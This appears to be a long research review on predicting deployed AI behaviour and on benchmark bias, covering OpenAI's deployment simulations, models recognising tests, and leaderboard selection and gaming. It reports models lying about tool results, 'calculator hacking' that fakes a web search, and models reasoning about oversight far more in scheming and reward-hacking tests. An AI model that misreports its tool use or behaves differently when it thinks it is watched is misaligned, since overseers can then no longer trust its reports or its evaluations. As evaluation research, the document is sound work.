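The researchers drew user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with one GPT-5-series model, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the next model in the series write the reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. After each release, the same graders checked the new model's real replies. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It represents only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because it leaves out business customers, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to share their data.

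The difficult sample was a set of prompts that OpenAI already used for launch decisions. These also came from real conversations, but OpenAI had picked them because earlier models misbehaved on them. They cover nine of the 20 categories.

The researchers froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. They had registered a first set before the model's release in March 2026, but replaced it in April after improving the simulation. The forecasts for the two earlier models are retrospective.

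Across the three releases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 cases that both methods covered. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). The simulation was the correct method in all five cases where only one was right. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, on which every model had a failure rate of 0%, so the prompts gave no direction. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

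Predicting the rates themselves was harder. To turn results on the difficult prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. The table shows rates for GPT-5.4 in six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model's real rate | Simulation's forecast | Forecast from difficult prompts | GPT-5.4's real rate |
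|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | none | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | none | 207 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 54 | 110 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 19 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | none | 35 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13 | 12 | 0.7 | 11 |

The simulation was closer to deployed use than the difficult prompts were in six of nine categories. The registered test of this comparison gave p = 0.047, but only after the researchers corrected an error when they had already seen the outcomes, and they do not count the result as confirmatory.

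They had also predicted that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change, which reuses the previous model's rate, but it did not. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The April forecasts had seemed to do better (p = 0.20) until the researchers found that they had recorded the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268. Common misbehaviours have the most influence on the score, so the simulation's loss on fabricated facts alone was larger than its overall deficit.

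The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the error of a no-change forecast equals the size of the change, so selecting categories with large changes selects the ones where that forecast did badly. Nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

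OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the simulation's median error as a factor of 1.5. The no-change forecast's median error, calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, is also about 1.5. Its largest error was a factor of about 5, compared with 21 for the simulation. The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common.

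### Why the largest errors occurred

A forecast of this kind can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated model behaves differently from the deployed one. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of its own real conversations again. Let r(old) be its simulated rate on the previous model's conversations and r(new) its simulated rate on its own. Then

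forecast / real rate = [r(old) / r(new)] × [r(new) / real rate].

The first ratio compares the same simulated model on two sets of conversations, so it measures the shift in users' conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same mix of conversations, so it measures the mismatch between the test environment and the real one. The two errors can partly cancel each other out.

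The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold miss. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. In importance sampling terms, giving every old conversation a weight of 1 was roughly right, but the score function was wrong, and no reweighting of the conversations would have corrected it.

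A developer can measure this part of the error before a release by simulating the model already in use and comparing the results with its real rates. The shift in conversations is harder to anticipate. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions during those weeks confound the comparison. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

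Tool use makes the original environment harder to reproduce. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model simulate the tools' responses. When a GPT-5.4 detector had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it wrongly chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original transcript, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. This test used about 120,000 transcripts of coding work by OpenAI employees, a different population from the ChatGPT users in the main study.

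### WildChat as a public stand-in

Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting their chats be published. The researchers used each of the three newer models to regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

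The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but not enough to settle a choice between the models. An outsider would also lack the models' private reasoning, which the graders read when looking for dishonesty. Without it, the average error in the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance.

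WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because its users were talking to ChatGPT. The collection is also old and contains ordinary chats, so it would poorly represent the work people now give to agents. Still, outsiders usually can't use the no-change forecast instead, because they don't know the previous model's real rates.

### When a model can recognise a test

The study also measured how easily a model can tell tests from real use. GPT-5.2 produced the answers, and separate calls to GPT-5.2 served as a classifier that labeled each transcript as a test or real use. The classifier labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests in each of six groups of standard evaluations, which included coding, mathematics and alignment tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments as tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions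 or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the same request has two success rates, f_test(x) and f_use(x). A weighted score with exact weights and full coverage then estimates the average of f_test over the target, and the remaining error is

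E_p[f_test − f_use].

Neither more items nor better weights can reduce this error.

A test can be recognisable even if the two functions are the same. The detector recognised 99.9% of transcripts from AIME, the mathematics exam, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in only 1.5% of them. The model has little reason to do arithmetic differently in an exam. It reasoned about oversight in 62% of transcripts from tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) and 76% from tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is marked), compared with 0.12% of real conversations. An automated monitor also judged that this reasoning had influenced the model's decisions far more in those tests than in real use. The problem is therefore probably much worse for tests of honesty and safety than for tests of ability.

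In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how models' behaviour differs between tests and deployed use. They took 371 role-playing scenarios that tempt a model to deceive someone and had another model rewrite them to look more like real requests. For each scenario, they kept the version that scored as most realistic on a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Across six models, the rewriting reduced deceptive answers by 25 percentage points on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. On this evidence, the original tests made the models look worse than they would be in use, the reverse of the usual worry that models behave well only when watched.

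But the rewriting also changed what some of the prompts asked for. One original asks the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a rival for promotion. In the rewritten version, a user who wants that promotion asks how to turn a colleague against the rival. A model may write deceitful lines for a character but refuse to help a real person deceive someone, whether or not it recognises the prompt as a test. The probe also still classified most of the rewritten prompts as tests, and the share it classified as real rose only from 15% to 26%. The experiment shows that wording matters a great deal, but not that the whole effect comes from models recognising tests.

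Systems can also perform differently in tests and in use without recognizing that they are being tested. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their chat websites and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that benchmark evaluators normally use. Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API, but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% on the website. The correlation between the API and website rankings of the seven systems was only 0.11 on MMLU, where their scores were within about four points of each other, and 0.96 on a knowledge test where they ranged from 12% to 63%.

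Adding leaked versions of the websites' hidden instructions to the API requests barely reduced the gap. The companies do not disclose exactly which models they use for the websites and the API, so part of the gap may come from different models. For six of the nine benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used a short selection of especially informative questions, which may be more sensitive to small changes than the full benchmarks.

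### Text similarity between red-team prompts and chats

Few evaluators can measure behaviour in real use, but anyone with a public chat collection can compare its queries with test prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), of APIsec Research Labs, compared 9,089 real queries from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M with AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 on a measure based on word frequencies and 0.19 on one based on a neural network's representation of meaning. Between benchmark prompts and real queries, the averages were 0.057 and 0.055.

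This confirms that the benchmarks are narrow, as one would expect of sets devoted to harmful requests. People ask chatbots about all sorts of subjects, so two random real queries may differ from each other as much as a real query differs from a benchmark prompt. Kaur also stresses that the chat collection represents only ordinary use. The benchmarks could differ greatly from ordinary chats and still resemble real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

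Text similarity is also not a density ratio, p/q, so an average similarity of 0.057 doesn't show how to weight any request, or the size or direction of the selection bias. Two prompts can have nearly the same meaning and completely different failure rates, as Angell and colleagues' paraphrases showed, and prompts on unrelated subjects can have the same rate.

### What benchmarks contain and what people ask for

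Studies that sort benchmark items and real requests into the same categories come closer to a density ratio, because an evaluator can divide each category's share of one set by its share of the other. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with 1,229 problems from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests on GitHub. Of the real requests, 88% contained little beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. The other benchmark problems also included the desired behaviour, the steps that reproduce a bug or other details.

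The researchers then rewrote 381 of the benchmark problems to match the real requests, without changing the underlying task or the tests that decide whether a solution is correct. The average solve rate of the seven models they tested fell by 6.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed first, though its score fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second because its score fell less than those of competing models, from 49.1% to 44.0%. The second, third and fourth models had been within about one percentage point of each other, so a small change was enough to reorder them.

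This experiment measures the effect of the mismatch instead of inferring it from the texts. But part of the drop may come from how the tests grade answers, because they still check for the behaviour described in the original report, which a short request may not mention. Stating the desired behaviour in bug reports raised success by about 8 points. A real user could supply that detail in a second message, but the benchmark allows only one.

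The real requests came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. Its users most often wanted to understand existing code rather than have new code written, and they corrected or redirected the agent in nearly half of turns. A benchmark that contains only requests for finished patches therefore omits the most common type of request, and reweighting its problems cannot make up for the omission.

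In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) found similar gaps in a broader comparison. They used a dataset of over four million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, sorted by occupational task, and grouped the 100 most common tasks, just over half of all use, into six kinds of help. They found no widely used benchmark for two of these, reviewing work and structuring data. Reviewing work featured in about 59% of the use they examined, although one of their examples of it is correcting errors in software, which coding benchmarks do test to some extent. A task could count under several kinds of help, so the shares add up to more than 100% and cannot serve directly as weights.

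*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the American labour market. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Only 1.4% of benchmark examples involve management, where 88% of the work is digital, and 0.3% involve legal work. This comparison is with employment rather than with how people use agents. If programmers use agents far more than managers do, a test set meant to represent current use should contain a much larger share of programming than the labour market does. Employment shares are a better target for evaluating what agents could do across the economy.

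### Reweighting domains by usage

As in the three-type example, the correction replaces the benchmark's own domain weights with shares of real use. If the model's score in domain d is s_d and the domain's share of use is ω_d, the corrected score is

Σ ω_d s_d.

The correction equals the sum of each domain's change in weight times its score. For example, if every domain score lies between 80% and 95%, moving a fifth of the total weight between domains changes the overall score by at most 3 points. Publishing domain scores therefore lets readers see how much the choice of weights could matter, even when nobody knows the right weights.

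*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* explains how to apply the correction to several benchmarks. For MMLU, an evaluator needs the model's score in each of the 57 subjects and the share of real questions that fall into each. BIG-bench has 204 tasks, many of them deliberately unusual, so the paper uses its score to estimate performance on unusual requests only and combines it with the score from a more typical benchmark. If 10% of real requests are unusual, and a model scores 90% on the typical benchmark and 40% on the unusual one, the combined score is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40%, or 85%. In Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts and vote on the answers, so the mix of prompts is already closer to real use, but it reflects that website's visitors. The paper also suggests giving extra weight to domains where errors have serious consequences. The result is no longer a success rate over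 deployed requests, but it may be closer to what a buyer wants to know.

The same paper predicts that equal weighting makes models look too reliable. It compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with the greatest risk in the middle of long spans. If a bridge has one span of 2 metres and one of 8, the average span is 5 metres, but the span under a random point on the bridge averages 6.8 metres because long spans take up more of the bridge. In the paper's basic model, this effect makes the average error that users experience twice that measured by a benchmark that counts every span equally. The prediction depends on models being weakest in the largest regions of use, but developers have a strong incentive to improve the most common uses first. When common requests are the easy ones, as in the three-type example, weighting by usage raises the score.

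Reweighting can also make the estimate less precise. If bare requests make up 88% of real use and 7% of the benchmark, each bare problem in the two versions of SWE-bench has a weight of about 12.6, and each detailed one about 0.13. Then 1 + χ² is about 11, so by the usual rule the 1,229 problems give about as much precision as 110 direct draws. Using the weighted score would also mean assuming that the benchmark's few bare problems resemble real bare requests in every other way that matters. Rewriting the problems, as Kim and colleagues did, avoids the large weights but relies on another model to imitate how users write.

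Difficulty is the feature evaluators would most like to weight on, but it is also the hardest to get usage data for. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the results of at least 12 models to estimate the difficulty of each item in 25 benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1 for each benchmark. They measured the mismatch between a benchmark and a target distribution of difficulty by the Wasserstein distance W, the average distance the items would have to move along this scale to match the target. If the gap between two models' scores changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the target by at most L × W.

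Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from an even spread of difficulties. At a distance of exactly 0.10, with L = 1, the measured gap between two models can be wrong by up to 10 points, so a true lead of more than 10 points could not turn into a deficit. At 0.20, only leads of more than 20 points are safe from such a reversal. An even spread is a neutral reference for someone who knows nothing about the target, as Sun and colleagues show, but it is not the distribution of difficulties in deployed use. To find that distribution, an evaluator would have to run many models on a random sample of real requests and mark the answers, which would already give each model's score on deployed requests.

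### Why OpenAI keeps difficult tests

A random sample of real requests would still be a poor way to look for rare and severe failures. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For such failures, OpenAI continues to rely on difficult prompts, analyses of particular risks, and red-teaming, in which people or models try to provoke bad behaviour.

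Its argument is that a test built around a severe failure can show that the failure is possible and under what conditions, which may be enough reason to delay a release whatever the rate. Past traffic is also a weak guide to attackers, who search for requests that work and then repeat them. The poor forecasts from the difficult prompts are a reason not to read a lower failure rate on such a set as a sign that users will see fewer failures. They do not make the prompts less useful for finding severe failures, since OpenAI did not pick them to measure how often a failure occurs.

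The researchers propose combining the two kinds of sample. Future simulations could draw more heavily on conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct for this with weights, as in the experiments on rare failures. The difficult cases would then have a known relation to real traffic. This method could still miss failures that arise only from a new model's new tools or abilities, because no earlier conversation would bring them out.

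## Evidence on what developers select and report

OpenAI could check its forecasts against its own logs, and it published the errors it found. Outsiders usually see only the scores a developer publishes. A developer can influence those scores by choosing which results to report, which version of a model to submit and what to train it on.

| Developer's choice | What it changes | Does a larger test reduce the error? |
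|---|---|---|
| Which items or benchmarks to report | The proposal, q | No |
| Which version of the model to submit | Neither distribution, but the published score is the highest of several noisy ones | Yes |
| What to train the model on | The score function, f | No |

If a developer leaves out a benchmark, its items have no chance of being sampled, which creates selection bias if the model does unusually well or badly on them. Submitting the highest-scoring of several versions favours a version whose random errors raised its score. Training on test items raises the model's success rate on those items more than on similar requests from users, which weights based on an item's type can't correct.

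In practice these effects overlap. A developer who picks benchmarks after seeing the results also favors scores that are high by chance, and one who picks a model version by its benchmark score also favors the abilities that the benchmark measures.

### Choosing which results to report

Suppose a model is level with a rival on average over a large set of benchmarks, but its lead varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the leads follow a normal distribution and the developer reports only the better half, the average reported lead is 0.8 × 5, or 4 points. This average is misleading because it omits the other half of the results, even though each reported lead may be real and would reappear if someone ran the tests again with ten times as many items.

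In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) write that developers either choose which benchmark results to publish or build their own benchmarks. They give the example of BioMysteryBench, which Anthropic developed and used to evaluate Claude Fable 5. They cite earlier critics for the general claim and don't measure how much these practices raise scores. They also mention that Google reported 71.8% on MMLU for a Gemini model, while outside researchers found 65.2%. The two groups may have run the test differently, so the gap isn't clear evidence of selection.

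The choice of items within a benchmark can matter as much as the choice of benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, such as tests that reject correct solutions. Removing the faulty tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the rankings.

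Some increase is expected because even good models fail a task that rejects correct answers. Removing such tasks is sensible if the auditor applies the same standard to every task. A developer that checked only the tasks its own model failed would inflate that model's score, as the editor did in the earlier example. The audit shows how much a developer could inflate a score this way, but not that any developer has done so.

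### The best of several equally good versions

Selection on noise is easier to quantify. Suppose a developer tests k versions with the same true score s, and each measured score is s + σZᵢ, where σ is the standard error and the Zᵢ are independent standard normal draws. The highest measured score then exceeds s by σm_k on average, where m_k is the expected value of the largest of k such draws.

All k draws lie below z with probability Φ(z)ᵏ, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, so with φ as the normal density,

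m_k = ∫ z · kφ(z)Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz.

For two versions this equals 1/√π, or 0.56, and for ten it is 1.54.

Versions of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, so their errors are correlated when they answer the same items. If the correlation is ρ, we can write each error as

Zᵢ = √ρ · F + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ,

where F is common to all versions and the εᵢ are independent. F raises or lowers every version equally, and it averages to zero. The developer can only select on the εᵢ, which makes the inflation σm_k√(1 − ρ).

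| Versions tested | Inflation in standard errors, independent errors | Correlation 0.46 | Correlation 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.65 | 0.64 |

For the model with a true score of 87.5% on deployed requests, a random sample of 300 gives a standard error of 1.9 points. The highest score among ten equally good versions would average 90.4% if their errors were independent, and 89.7% if they correlated at 0.46. With 30,000 requests, the average excess over the true score for independent errors falls from 2.9 points to 0.3. The usual 95% interval around the highest score contains the true score only 78% of the time for ten independent versions, and about half the time for 27.

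Real versions differ in quality as well as luck. If their true scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, and their errors are independent, the winner's measured score exceeds the family's average by m_k√(σ² + τ²). A fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of this excess is inflation, and the rest is a real advantage that would persist in a new test of the same kind. A large gain from testing many versions therefore does not by itself indicate a large bias.

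### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors vote between two anonymous answers to their own prompts. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength πᵢ and a probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) of beating model j. The leaderboard converts these strengths into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

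In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data from several sources, covering two million votes and 243 models. They also collected a sample of votes between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. From the answers, they attributed 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Including Arena's separate image leaderboard brings Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate because models can name the wrong maker. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

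Arena let providers see the results of private tests and publish only the version they preferred. Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not calculate what Meta gained. They estimated the possible gain by simulation, using a family of versions with an average rating of 1200. In their summary, testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the detailed account, testing 20 versions raises it by about 50. The two figures can't both describe the same simulation, because the gain grows with the number of versions. By the formula above, the first implies that measured ratings have a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second implies 27.

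The team also ran live tests, in which two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The confidence intervals were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. A 17-point gap between identical models is therefore unsurprising, and publishing only the better of two results would raise the published rating by about 6 points on average.

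In the second test, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real. It is weak evidence of how much a typical provider gains, because it comes from one pair and Singh and colleagues describe the two ratings as the extreme ends of the scores obtained.

On Arena, different visitors with different prompts judge each version, so the errors should be close to independent. With a standard error of 11 points, luck alone would add 17 points to the top-rated of ten equally good versions and 22 to the top-rated of 27. If measured ratings varied as much as the 100-point simulation implies, only about 3 of the 100 points would be inflation. The other 97 would come from finding a version that Arena's visitors preferred. The developer would still have a 100-point advantage over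 a competitor who could submit only one version, but little of it would be rating error.

### The operators' reply and later rules

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that Singh and colleagues chose the simulation's variance arbitrarily, so the 100-point figure does not describe Arena. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new visitors vote. An 11-point gain is plausible for the part due to luck, because a rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, and the formula for 50 equally good versions then gives a gain of about 14.

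LMArena also notes that the identical models' confidence intervals overlap, and sees no evidence that their rankings would differ. The overlap is a good reason not to call the models different, but four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard, so a reader who looks only at ranks would wrongly conclude that they differ.

The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. It promised to state the rule more clearly. It also promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 new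 votes if the provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

Another dispute was about whether the tested model was the one people could use. Willison (2025), a blogger on software and AI, quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added Meta's downloadable version to the leaderboard. The published rating belonged to a different model, so the error was in the score function.

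By the following spring, the operators, now called Arena, had changed the rules, according to their *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Providers may still test several versions anonymously and withdraw them before release, and Arena shares the results with them privately. If a provider releases a tested version, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, however many versions the provider tested. Providers that want a score published at an early release on Arena must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. The rules don't include Singh and colleagues' main proposal, which was to publish the score of every version tested.

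Fresh votes remove the effect of luck only gradually if the old votes still count. After 3,000 private votes and 2,000 fresh ones, three fifths of the inflation would remain. Discarding the private votes would remove it at once. Arena can do this kind of thing. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records, without giving a reason, that in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since July 1. Even if the private votes were discarded, fresh votes would not correct for a version's special appeal to Arena's visitors, because the same sort of people cast them.

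A later statement of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that reweighting keeps the ratings unbiased however often each model appears. This is an ordinary use of importance weights, and Arena can make the correction because it sets the probabilities with which models meet. It doesn't set the probabilities of the prompts, and the mix shifted towards longer and harder prompts and more coding when it began counting votes from a new source in May 2026. People can change the proposal distribution by choosing prompts that favour a model, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) finds that this can move the rankings.

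### How many hidden versions a lead can withstand

Outsiders who see a published lead do not know how many versions the developer tried or how similar they were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden versions it would take to make a lead statistically insignificant. They assume that no version is truly better than a given rival, and calculate the chance that the best-scoring one would still appear ahead by as much as the published lead. This chance is highest when every version is exactly as good as the rival, because worse versions are less likely to produce a large lead.

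The required lead varies with the lowest correlation one is willing to assume between the hidden versions. Singh and colleagues attributed 27 versions to Meta. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, the lead required for 27 versions is the same as for 5 to 19 independent ones. The required lead would be too large if all 27 were treated as independent and too small if they were ignored.

The right correlation to use depends on how the score weights the questions. Yang and Chen fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in five ways and tested the resulting versions on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 mathematical word problems. Pooled over all questions, the versions' results correlated at 0.90. But the score they were studying gives the two benchmarks equal weight, and GSM8K contributes 91% of the score's sampling variance. The correlation between the versions' errors in that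 score was only 0.46.

When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's subjects, rather than the questions within them, as the random draws, the correlation rose to 0.92. With 27 versions, the inflation would be 1.47 standard errors at a correlation of 0.46 and 0.57 at 0.92. The lower correlation is appropriate for estimating how the models would do on new questions in the same subjects, and the higher one for estimating how they would do on new subjects. An outsider cannot check in either case whether a developer's private versions resemble these five.

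The Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models by their average score on six fixed benchmarks. In 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models, the higher model's lead was too small to be significant, even without any correction for hidden versions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. The leads are small partly because many of the 395 ranked models are bound to have nearly equal scores, and the result doesn't cast doubt on comparisons between models far apart on the list.

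Hidden selection could therefore change the conclusion in only three cases. The third-ranked model's lead is no longer significant if the developer tried three or more versions. The first-ranked model's lead, at 2.61 standard errors, is significant only if one assumes that the hidden versions correlate at 0.69 or more, or at 0.85 or more after allowing for selection in the test's other inputs. On this leaderboard, ordinary sampling error is a much more common reason to doubt a rank than hidden testing.

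The calculation also assumes that the developer had a fixed set of versions before testing them. Yang and Chen's guarantee doesn't apply if the developer uses each result to build the next version.

### Training towards the test

Singh and colleagues measured how much a developer can gain by training on Arena's data. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o to judge their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

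| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard but did not improve the MMLU score. It changed the score function on one kind of prompt, so the improvement would be real for an evaluator whose target resembles Arena but not for one whose target resembles MMLU. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, whereas people vote on Arena. Singh and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. That correlation comes from models in general and could be weaker for models trained specifically on this kind of prompt.

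Past Arena data is more useful because prompts repeat. Of the Arena prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Access to the data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, and that 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Singh and colleagues do not show that any provider trained on this data to raise its rating.

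Training on a benchmark's own questions is a more direct way to raise a score. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat each dataset in a benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate. Training on a dataset then resembles bribing a voter to rank one candidate first. They calculate the smallest number of datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place, assuming the model then gets everything in those datasets right.

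If a leaderboard ranks models by their average score, a developer's best strategy is to train on the datasets with the most room for improvement. Suppose a model averages 60% over MMLU's 57 subjects and the leader averages 75%. The model needs 57 × 15 = 855 more points to catch up. If it scores 45% in each of its weakest subjects, raising one of them to 100% adds 55 points, so 16 subjects are enough.

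The table gives the median number of datasets across all models on each leaderboard. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning tasks. Under pairwise majority, a model wins if it equals or beats each rival on at least half of the datasets. A model's mean win rate is the share of models it equals or beats on each dataset, averaged over the datasets.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
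|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean win rate is hardest to manipulate because a model's large gain on one dataset counts only by how many other models it overtakes there. When scores are averaged, the same gain can make up for small deficits on many other datasets. Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets under the mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, since standard software solved the problem exactly for both leaderboards.

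These medians describe a typical model, but developers of models near the top have the strongest temptation to manipulate the ranking. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could rank first by average score if their developers trained them on at most five subjects. Under the mean win rate only one could, and that must be the model already in first place. Manipulation would also be harder than the calculation suggests, because training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly and may harm performance on other tasks. The analysis also assumes that no rival does the same. It measures how vulnerable the ranking rules are and doesn't estimate how often developers exploit them.

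### Comparing reported and unreported benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models look more capable on the benchmarks their developers report than on others, as they should if developers commonly trained towards those benchmarks or reported only flattering ones. It found no significant difference. The researchers work at Epoch AI, a research institute, and at Google DeepMind, which funded the study and is one of the developers it covers.

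Their method works like item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of single items, and it estimates every model's capability on a common scale. The researchers estimated each model's capability once from nine benchmarks that developers had reported and once from ten that developers had not. They used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult.

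Capabilities were estimated to be 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so this equals two to three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random and measured the difference each time. With different benchmarks anchoring the scale, the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22.

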